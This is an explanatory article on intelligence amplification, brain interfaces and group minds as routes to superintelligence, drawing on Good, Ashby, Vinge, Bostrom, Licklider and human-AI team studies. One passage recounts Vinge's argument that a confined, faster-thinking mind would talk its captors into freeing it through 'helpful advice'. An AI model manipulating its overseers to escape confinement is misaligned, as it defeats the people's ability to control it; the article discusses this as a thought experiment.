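# Linking human minds to machines and to each other as a route to superintelligence

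## What superintelligence, amplification and linked minds mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds across nearly all fields. Most writing on how one might come about describes engineers building an artificial intelligence and improving it until no person can match it. Other proposals would connect human minds to computers, or to other human minds, so closely that the combination outthinks any unaided person. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, lists amplified people and networks of people as routes, along with thinking machines. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and earlier models of the future fail.

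The second approach is usually called intelligence amplification, or IA. It increases what a person or group can work out by improving their tools, interfaces or connections, with the humans still part of the system. Drugs and genetic selection might also make people smarter, but they are a different route because they alter the brain without connecting it to anything.

### Three forms of superintelligence

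Many later writers follow an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is therefore not a superintelligence. A digital computer, a set of networked computers or a culture of brain tissue could qualify, whether or not it was conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they do things no individual can, but said they are not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

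Faster and richer connections between people might fix the poor performance of groups. The complaint that a group is not an intellect is separate, and whether it holds depends partly on what one counts as a single thinker. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* does include groups, as one of three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original did. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes a passage in which an emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. (Four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of unbroken thought.) At a million times biological speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual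 work in one working day.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the definition reproduced in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. Because the definition compares a system with current ones, no existing company or research community can meet it. Bostrom's example is an organisation of very many knowledge workers, so well coordinated that they can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. Pollock's review of *Superintelligence* quotes his warning that such an organisation might still neglect some risk to human survival, grow explosively for a short while and then collapse. A collective can count as superintelligent without being wise, which makes this a looser standard than the one Bostrom set in 1998.

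A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The gap would be like the one between people and other animals, which extra time would not close. A dog given a thousand years would still not learn algebra. Bostrom speculates that progress on philosophy's oldest problems has been so slow because the human cortex is badly suited to them. A mind that solved those problems with concepts no human can form would be a quality superintelligence.

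The forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares them on the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. Groups do best when a problem breaks into parts that different members can solve and check independently. Some problems do not break up that way, and Bostrom thought that a "loosely integrated" collective could not solve them unless it first amplified its own intelligence. The case for linking minds very closely depends largely on whether tighter connections would let a group solve such problems. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually produce the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in what they can do directly.

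### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that one superior intellect could build the next is older. In Good's 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that most authors date to 1965. In steps:

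1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, so step 3 applies again.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

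Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had left out its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Step 4 is implicit in Good's text, and step 3 is a stronger claim than it seems. The first two steps imply that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself, which the explosion requires. The definition in step 1 is also stricter than the argument needs, since a machine that was superior at design and mediocre at poetry would do just as well. The 1959 version, with its "good enough" machine, in effect used this weaker requirement.

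These steps require a designer, a design skill that grows with intelligence, and a product whose gains go back into the designing. The designer need not be a machine. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant rewrote the passage with "person" for "machine" and "the improvement of people" for "the design of machines", and it read as well as before. Good had already considered a human version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). If machine intelligence hit a ceiling, Good wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and added that if one did, it might last only until the bred geniuses attacked the problem.

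The rewritten argument drew two objections in the same discussion. The first was that a person far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could master any field given time to study it, but not every field at once, because one lifetime and one memory are too small. This is a problem more for the definition than for the argument, for the reason just given about poetry. The second, more serious objection was that an "ultraintelligent wasp" might surpass all other wasps at everything wasps do and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a better mind. Being far more capable than others of one's kind doesn't guarantee the ability to take the next step. This problem applies to both the human and machine versions of the argument, and whether enhanced people could keep enhancing themselves depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

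### What an amplifier does

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave "amplification" a fairly exact sense. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins with muscle power. The real advance came from Watt's engine, which tapped power already present in nature, and not from breeding stronger slaves, as the Romans could have tried. A modern workman whose muscles supply a tenth of a horsepower can use a thousand. Ashby reckoned that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let its user bring an IQ of a million to a problem.

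For Ashby, amplifying intelligence meant increasing the power of appropriate selection. Producing ideas is easy. A child doodling at random could write the 13-symbol identity cos²x + sin²x = 1, and Ashby calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air produce it in coded form more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child would write that the sum equals 2 just as readily, and lacks the mathematician's skill of rejecting wrong versions.

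Selection is measured in bits. One bit is the choice made by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each further question doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so twenty questions are enough to pick one item from about a million, and choosing one of N equally likely items takes log₂N bits. Ashby gave the example of a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and makes a one-bit selection by deciding to ring Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The arrangement has amplified the man's choice in the sense that his one bit determined a selection of 15.6 bits.

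A designer can use a small amount of selection to start a process that does most of the selecting, just as a stoker spends a little energy shovelling coal, which then supplies the energy to turn a factory's wheels. Ashby used this comparison to answer the standard objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. By the same reasoning, he replied, medieval engineers could have proved that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, gives the example of chess. If the programmer writes out all the good moves by hand, the computer can be no better than the programmer, but it can become better if it works through more alternatives than the programmer could and remembers which ones succeeded.

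Ashby also asked how long selection would take. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. If only whole combinations can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to try and the search is hopeless. If each component can be tested alone, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Bostrom later put the same condition, that components can be tested separately, on collective intelligence.

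Amplifiers of this kind add to their input from another source rather than enlarging the input itself. The model case in Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a boy who can manage heavy weights only because his father does the lifting. Similarly, a crane amplifies power from the point of view of a man who has a ship to load, although its designer sees only power supplied by coal or oil.

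The example of the father and the boy also shows how easily amplifying a person can become replacing one. In Ashby's design, people specify what they want (unemployment below 100,000, say) and the machine searches for a society that satisfies it, "without further reference to the designer". This is closer to what is now called artificial intelligence than to IA. The same difficulty arose in the *SRG 4* discussion. One participant argued that a team of humans with better and better AI tools has no upper limit, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

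A workable test of whether a system amplifies a person or replaces them is to remove the person and see whether the results get worse. If they do, the system amplifies the person. If they stay the same or improve, the machine has replaced the person, even if the person still appears to be in charge. A person can contribute while doing little of the work. A crane driver supplies almost none of the lifting power, but without the driver the load ends up in the wrong place. Applying the test requires measuring the machine working alone, as well as comparing the person's results with and without it.

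### Kinds of link

Links differ in what they connect a person to and in whether the signals have to pass through the senses and muscles. The loosest link to a machine is ordinary use through a screen or speech. Someone who consults an AI system, for example, types or talks and then reads or listens, so every word passes through their muscles or senses.

A brain implant can pass information between a person and a computer without using the hands or eyes. It is one kind of brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from a brain into a computer, writes signals from a computer into a brain, or both. Enthusiasts have hoped for implants that give perfect recall and fast arithmetic.

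A person can also be linked to other people. Members of such a network still communicate by reading, listening and speaking, so no single connection is closer than the one between a person and a screen. Organisation joins the members by determining who passes what to whom, what rewards people for passing it on truthfully, and how the group combines their answers. Bostrom counted the internet as a whole among the networks that might one day become superintelligent. Good had noted in 1962 that human committees are limited by having to communicate through "the slow medium of speech". Machines do not have to, and if they communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. A group mind is the human equivalent: several people, with or without machines, connected so closely that one may treat the whole as one thinker.

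The brain-to-brain interface is the closest link of all. A device records signals from one person's brain, and a computer relays them to a device that stimulates another person's brain, bypassing speech and the senses. Bostrom doubted that such a link could simply download thoughts, because each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format to copy.

### Reading and writing brain signals

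Direct links depend on neurons, the brain's signalling cells. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 connections. A neuron signals by firing, which means producing a brief electrical pulse. Recording neurons means detecting their electrical activity. Stimulating them means acting on them from outside to make them fire or to change how readily they fire.

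Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal, and each electrode picks up the combined activity of very many neurons firing at once. EEG can therefore detect when large groups of neurons are active together, but it can't pick out the activity of individual neurons.

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil against the head gives off a short magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and sets up a current in the brain tissue beneath. A pulse can make a hand twitch when aimed at the area that controls movement, or make the person see a flash of light when aimed at the visual area. Like EEG, TMS needs no surgery but is coarse, since each pulse affects a whole patch of tissue. Because EEG only reads and TMS only stimulates, a brain-to-brain experiment without surgery can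 use EEG for the sender and TMS for the receiver.

Implanted electrodes sit on the surface of the brain or inside it. Those inside can record the firing of individual neurons, and many can also stimulate neurons. Implanting electrodes requires surgery, which carries risks of bleeding and infection, and they may work less well as tissue grows around them.

Two numbers describe how good such a device is. Interface capacity is how many neural signals it can record or stimulate, usually given as a number of channels. The information rate is how many bits per second a person conveys or uses in a task. An implant that measures each of 1,000 channels 20,000 times a second, with 10 bits per measurement, sends 200 million bits to the computer every second. If its user spells out messages by choosing one of 32 equally likely symbols each second, the user's information rate is 5 bits per second without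 mistakes and lower with them. Doubling the channels would double the data sent to the computer but might not change the user's information rate.

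## Vinge's scenarios of amplified people and group minds

Vernor Vinge, who died in 2024, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and won three Hugo Awards for his science-fiction novels. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. It lists four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than any person's:

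1. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge's term "intelligence amplification" covers the second and third routes. He expected any of the four to change the pace of progress, and he explained why by comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such tests much faster still would surpass people about as much as people have surpassed other animals, and could use the same advantage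 to create their own successors.

Vinge expected the Singularity partly because there were several routes to it, so if one failed, another might still work. But the first three all need better computer hardware, which makes them less independent than they look. When Vinge imagined how the Singularity might fail to happen, he supposed that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, so that the computers of 1992 were as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off before producing superhuman intelligence. He did not ask whether amplification would stop as well. It might not, since a system that already includes human brains doesn't first need hardware that matches them.

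### Why people might be the easier starting point

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a "much easier road" to superhumanity than AI alone. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, so building on human minds ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one from nothing. He thought the process was already under way without most of its developers noticing, because every improvement in finding or sharing information adds something to natural intelligence. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

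That example proves little. The tests were written for people working alone, and a perfect score doesn't mean the pair can do anything a clever person couldn't do with more time.

Vinge also offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind based on growing crystals. In his theory, the newer form eventually took over and the crystals dropped out, which is a discouraging precedent for humans if machines are the newer form.

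The main argument has two weak points. First, adding to a brain is easy only where the brain does the interpreting. A screen can rely on the eyes and the visual system as they are, but a link that bypasses the senses has to deliver signals the brain can use. In his own estimates for implants, Vinge assumed that faster links need much more detailed knowledge of the brain's wiring. Second, he assumed that AI researchers would first have to figure out "what we really are". The engineers behind the AI systems of the 2020s trained large networks on examples without figuring that out, and they still understand only partly how the resulting systems work.

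### Projects for a computer science department

*The Coming Technological Singularity* discusses amplification largely by listing projects that a university department could have started in 1993. Several pair one person with one machine. Vinge suggested that people take part in solving problems they usually leave to computers, such as hill-climbing. A hill-climbing program looks for the best solution by repeatedly making small changes that improve the current one, and it can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even when better ones exist. Nobody can picture the full range of solutions to a problem with hundreds of variables, but a good display might show enough of it for a person to see where the program should try next.

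Vinge wanted artists to have more than labour-saving tools. He pointed to the computer artist Karl Sims, whose programs bred patterns while a person chose which ones survived. This is amplification in Ashby's sense. If the screen shows sixteen patterns, choosing one provides only four bits of selection, but over many generations those choices steer the program through a space of images that no one could search by hand.

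Another project would let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Letting computers compete had helped AI research, and Vinge hoped that letting teams compete would do the same for research on amplification. When he reread I. J. Good's essay on the ultraintelligent machine, he realised that Good had already proposed such teams and had speculated that a partnership between humans and machines might be a step towards that machine. He added notes on this in 2003, which are included in Vinge (2013), a reprint of his essay in *Technological Singularity*.

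Vinge complained that decision support systems, programs that advise managers and other professionals, were too "oracular" because the program gave answers and the user only received them. He wanted symmetrical systems, in which the user would guide the program as much as the program informed the user. He also asked for interfaces that didn't tie people to a desk. He noted that commercial demand was already funding their development, and smartphones have since provided them.

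The remaining projects join people to each other. Companies were already selling groupware, which is software that helps a team work together over a network. Vinge proposed that designers treat the team as a "combination organism" and write something like rules of order for it. Software could keep a meeting on topic better than a chairman can, help members share what they know without quarrels over pride, and let everyone draw on shared databases. He limited the proposal to teams with a common task, because in a political meeting the software would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. The aim was a team "more effective than their component members". He didn't say whether the team has to outperform its average member or its best one, which is much harder.

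Vinge thought that the Internet was the fastest-moving item on the list and might bring the Singularity before anything else did. His evidence was USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion groups that predates the Web, where system administrators posted their problems and strangers answered. He suspected that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without the edge this "group mind" gave to the people who maintained them. The network solved problems that its members could not solve individually, but each answer probably came from someone who already knew it, so USENET mostly helped match questions to the right people. That can be extremely useful without producing any idea that no member could have had alone.

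### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge introduced his two grades of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He described a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He called a mind with human abilities but much greater speed weakly superhuman.

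He added that it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, one week outside is about 19,000 years inside. Elsewhere in the 1993 essay he wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. By that measure, the prisoner would reach that point within a day or two of outside time.

Strong superhumanity, like Bostrom's quality superintelligence, means a mind that is better in kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like. His example was a dog's mind run so fast that it gets a thousand years to think, and he clearly doubted that it would reach any human insight. But he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

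The remark about rewiring matters most for amplification, because speed alone would give only weak superhumanity and none of Vinge's projects makes neurons fire faster. An interface or a network might instead change how parts are connected, for example by giving a person a much larger working memory, or by joining several people's knowledge so that one train of thought can use all of it. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether such rewiring would take a human beyond the human level, as it might take a dog beyond the canine level.

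Vinge had tried the experiment in fiction long before, in his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). The reading list for a conference talk by Vinge (2005) describes the story's hero as the first experimental subject, a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. A radio link to a computer gives the animal, Norman, a vast memory and the means to reason with it. He escapes from the laboratory, but the link weakens with distance, so he becomes less clever the farther he runs. His intelligence comes from the combination, since neither the chimpanzee nor the computer could have planned the escape alone. Vinge could write Norman because the 

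amplified chimpanzee is only about as intelligent as his author. The natural sequel was about the first human subject, but when Vinge tried a story of that sort, the magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

"True Names" (1981) depicts minds somewhat beyond the human level. Its characters enter a shared imaginary world through electrodes on the scalp, over a link of about fifty thousand baud, far less than video needs. Their imaginations fill in the scene from sparse cues. In a fight with a mysterious opponent called the Mailman, two of them take over more and more of the world's computers, until they can attend to an enormous number of events at once. Afterwards the hero's own mind can't hold what he understood at the height of the battle. Most of that understanding was presumably in the machines, since such a slow link could hardly have carried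 it.

The Mailman turns out to be a program that answers slowly because it can imitate a person only at less than normal speed. The hero's ally, an old woman in real life, starts moving her personality into the same program piece by piece so that something of her will survive her body. As the program holds more of her, the combination depends less on the living woman, and what began as an amplified person becomes a machine.

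### Selves that can merge and change size

In the last part of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge considered how many strongly superhuman beings there would be. He expected such minds to communicate at variable bandwidth, from very low rates to rates far above those of speech or writing. They could then copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that there may be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

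Two people talking exchange far less information than the parts of either brain exchange with each other, so it is easy to say where one mind stops and the other begins. If information passed between the two brains at close to the rate it passes within them, the boundary would be hard to draw, and if someone could turn that rate up and down, the boundary would move. Vinge thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil would fit such a world badly, because they assume isolated, unchanging minds joined by low-bandwidth links.

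Whether linked minds count as one must depend on what they do with the data as well as on bandwidth, since two computers copying files over a very fast cable do not become one computer.

*Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996) describes how this might work, using bacteria and business corporations as models. Bacteria pass genes to one another across a very wide range of types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Corporations also compete without much loss of life, and they change size by merging and splitting. Vinge imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Very large minds would form to work on an extremely complex problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, for jobs that required moving about or working over poor connections. He found this prospect frightening because it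 undermines the idea of a persistent self, but he did not think it was necessarily cruel.

The novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) explores the idea through the Tines, dog-like aliens that cannot choose their bandwidth. Four to eight of them form a pack, which is a single person. The members exchange thoughts as ultrasound through drum-like organs on their bodies. A member alone is little better than an animal, and a pack that shrinks to two or three becomes dull or confused. Adding members helps only up to a point. A very large pack has trouble holding together as one self, and the huge crowds that live in the tropics have no individual selves at all. In his 2003 notes, Vinge raised the same possibility for the Internet. He asked whether humanity plus its machines would be self-aware, or whether self-awareness is a necessary part of intelligence only within a limited range of sizes.

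A pack's members must also stay close together, because ultrasound fades quickly in air and any sound takes about three milliseconds to cover a metre. Members that stray too far hear each other faintly and late, and the pack stops working as one mind. When two packs come too close, each picks up the other's thoughts and loses track of its own. Packs therefore talk from a distance, and they are astonished that humans can work shoulder to shoulder and remain separate people. Later in the novel, radio "cloaks" carry the thoughts electronically, and a pack that wears them can spread across kilometres and still be one person, since the connection between its members sets the boundary of the self.

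Packs also outlive their members. One traveller loses a member, takes in a survivor of another pack, and continues with a somewhat changed character. A ruler called Woodcarver has kept roughly the same self for centuries by breeding replacements from her own members.

The Tines illustrate a drawback that the 1993 essay does not discuss. A link close enough to make one mind out of several also makes it hard for neighbouring minds to cooperate closely, because anything more than talk starts to dissolve them. Vinge's superhumans avoid this only because they can adjust the link, and any real system would need the same control. The novel gives a consistent picture of what such minds might be like, but it is not evidence that human brains could join in the same way.

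### How the scenarios changed

Vinge originally held that no one could foresee what superhuman minds would be like. In replies to critics in the late 1990s, he partly accepted the economist Robin Hanson's view that people could understand such minds at least in general terms. Vinge wrote that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being, while an enormous amount of work went on beneath it. Such a creature would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good "intuition". This is his most concrete account of what being amplified might feel like. Answers would come to the user as hunches do now, without the user knowing how.

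In a 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the passage through the Singularity takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours. By then he valued amplification partly because it could help researchers keep up as events neared the runaway. It might not slow anything down, but it could allow some thoughtful control, and the Internet could bring very large numbers of people into the effort. He also had doubts about the safety of amplified humans.

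His next list, of five scenarios, appeared in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. AI, amplification through interfaces and biomedical improvement of the brain were already on his 1993 list. The other two scenarios are versions of the 1993 network route. In the Internet scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia scenario, the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough on its own.

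Vinge thought that the Internet scenario would leave the most room to argue about whether the Singularity had happened, because there might be no obvious superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, since reality would seem to have woken up. The resulting mind would be nothing like a human one. Digital Gaia also falls outside intelligence amplification as he had defined it, because people are no longer a necessary part of the system.

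The amplification scenario seemed close to Vinge in 2008. In an essay that year, he described a display in front of the user's eyes that combined Internet search with mathematics and modelling software, and gave the wearer a kind of synthetic intuition about the surroundings. The same essay also made it harder to see how amplification could play the helpful role he had given it in 2005. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which a research group gets one experiment right and the result transforms the world in hours. People would have to be amplified already, because there would be no time to start.

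His novel *Rainbows End* (2006) combines the interface and Internet scenarios. In its San Diego of 2025, people wear computers in their clothes and see overlays through contact lenses. Schoolchildren learn to assemble answers from distant strangers, and intelligence agencies pool large numbers of analysts for a single emergency. A rapid training technique can give someone a new speciality, but heavy users may get stuck in one speciality and lose their own personality. A character called Rabbit, who recruits and coordinates people online, may or may not be an AI.

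Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, left open whether the book's characters were living through a Singularity. He said the book could be read as showing how the Internet helps ordinary people act more wisely than their elites even without one, depending on what one makes of its hints of "incipiently transhuman players". He used "group minds" in the same everyday sense in a 2012 talk. According to the blog post *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, he meant technologies that let ordinary people solve problems together at a new speed and scale, not literal group minds like the Tines.

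The largest change came in a talk to an AI conference, where Vinge (2010) pointed out that the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people, however good the connections become, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom". Suppose that people and machines contribute equally today, that their contributions add up, and that the machine part doubles every two years while the human part stays fixed. In twenty years the machines would contribute 1,024 times as much as the people. Removing every human would then reduce the system's output by less than 0.1 per cent, so it would be hard to call the system amplified humanity.

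The conclusion assumes that the contributions of people and machines add together. If people supply something the machines lack, as a driver does for a crane, the output is more like a product than a sum, and the conclusion no longer follows. In the same talk, Vinge paraphrased an idea of this kind from the science-fiction writer David Brin. It builds on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, which does much of our perceiving and reasoning. Brin suggested that computers might form a "neo-neocortex" on top of it, with as much processing power as anyone cared to add. The organic part would go on doing what people have always been good at, which is wanting things and setting goals.

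Brin's division of labour gives the human a permanent job that takes very little bandwidth, much as the man in Ashby's example needs one bit to choose his plumber. It works well as long as the person can tell whether the result is what they wanted. But goals usually depend on knowledge, because people revise what they want when they learn what is possible and what it would require. Someone who can't follow the options has to rely on the machine's description of them, so the machine would be making part of the choice. Vinge seems to have had a similar doubt. He said that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in the context of amplification.

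### The forecast in December 2026

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the forecast in his 2003 notes, the 2008 essay and the 2010 talk, adding in the last two the condition that no catastrophe intervened. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had projected in 1988 that machines would have roughly the raw power of a human brain by 2010, and that year Vinge judged that hardware still seemed to be on track.

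The Singularity did not arrive before Vinge's early limit, and his late limit, 2030, is four years away. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* made a stronger prediction, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023. As of December 2026, no system exceeds the best people across nearly all fields. But AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it. A Singularity by 2030 looks far less outlandish now than it did when Vinge picked the date.

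Vinge was less accurate about which route would advance faster. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building AI, but AI is ahead. The Internet has mattered a great deal, partly because engineers trained AI systems on the questions, answers and arguments that people had posted for one another, a use that his list of projects didn't include.

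## People working with AI through ordinary screens and speech

Thirty-three years before Vinge's essay, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that people and computers should think together in real time. He borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means a close partnership between different organisms. His example was a fig tree that only one kind of insect pollinates. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can do without the other.

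Licklider thought that no existing machine worked with its user in this way. Some machines only extended the arm or the eye. In large automated systems, operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

He based his case for something better partly on a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He stopped recording in full detail when he found that keeping records had become his main activity. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Converting the figures took several hours, and then he saw the answer in seconds. He also admitted that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would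 take.

Licklider's record implies that the work left to the person limits how much such a partnership can gain, however fast the computer becomes. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, the other 15 per cent of the work would take as long as before, and Licklider would work 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. If the computer did the preparation ten times faster, he would work 1/(0.15 + 0.085), or about 4.3, times as fast. As Licklider pointed out, the 85 per cent comes from one man observing himself, so the exact figures matter less than the form of the calculation.

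He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, judge results and handle very rare situations. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. He did not expect this to last, conceding that machines alone might eventually do most of the thinking. He cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do much militarily significant thinking by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

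### When a team beats both of its members

A person may do better with an AI than without one, yet worse than the AI would do alone. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 problems and gets 900 right. A person checks the answers and overrides 100 of them. Thirty overrides correct errors and 70 replace right answers with wrong ones, so the team scores 900 + 30 − 70 = 860. If the person would have scored 800 alone, the team does 60 better than the person but 40 worse than the AI. A trial that compared only people with AI and people without it would show the improvement but not the loss.

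If the AI alone scores A, and the person's overrides fix r errors and spoil s right answers, the team scores A + r − s. There is a joint gain when this total is higher than both A and the person's own score. When the AI is the stronger partner, this only requires r to be greater than s. A person who is worse than the AI overall can therefore still help if they are better on the problems where they overrule it. For example, someone who could solve only 600 of the problems alone would raise the AI's score from 900 to 920 if they overrode 40 answers, fixing 30 and spoiling 10.

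Improving the AI makes this harder. If the AI gets 990 of 1,000 problems right, there are only ten errors to find. A person who still overrides 100 answers can fix at most ten and must spoil at least 90, so the team can't score above 910. To be useful, the person has to pick out a few errors the AI missed and leave nearly everything else alone.

The sum describes someone correcting finished answers to separate problems. In much real work, the person and the machine can do different parts of one job, so there may be no overrides to count. The test of removing the person still works in such cases, but a fair test gives the AI the same time, computing power and quality of instructions that it had in the team. The test measures only what the person in the partnership adds, not what other people contributed earlier, such as the AI's training text.

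### Chess teams

Chess suits the test well because players agree on what counts as winning and chess engines can play without a human. Vinge had called for tournaments between human-computer teams in 1993. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer beside each of them. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. He later explained that the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, and so had helped the weaker player more.

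The best-known success came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers against a field that included several grandmasters with computers of their own. The winners were skilled at running chess engines. They compared the moves that different programs recommended and had the programs search critical positions more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one.

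One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, and the result depended on the engines of the time. They calculated far better than people but still misjudged some long-term plans. Different engines also misjudged different positions, so an attentive person had errors to correct.

Today the leading chess engines are rated above 3,600 on the computer lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The two scales do not match exactly, because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other. If the gap were 700 points, the standard formula would give the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−700/400)), or about 98 per cent. A grandmaster who overrules such an engine will usually replace a good move with a worse one.

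People might still add something in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to consider a move. But the great majority of games between top correspondence players are drawn, so it is hard for anyone to show an advantage. The benefit of pairing people with engines seems to have faded as engines stopped making errors that people could recognise, and no single match marks its end.

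### Experiments that measure the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for the same pattern across many tasks. Their search found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. The researchers registered their method in advance, which limits the scope for choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

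On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two partners alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, so the teams fell short by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The teams usually beat people working alone, so a study without an AI-only condition would not have shown this shortfall.

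Two of the experiments show that it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. In the first, also discussed in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024), the task was to spot fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In the second, the task was to classify pictures of birds. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who knew more about birds than the AI did were apparently also better at judging when to rely on it.

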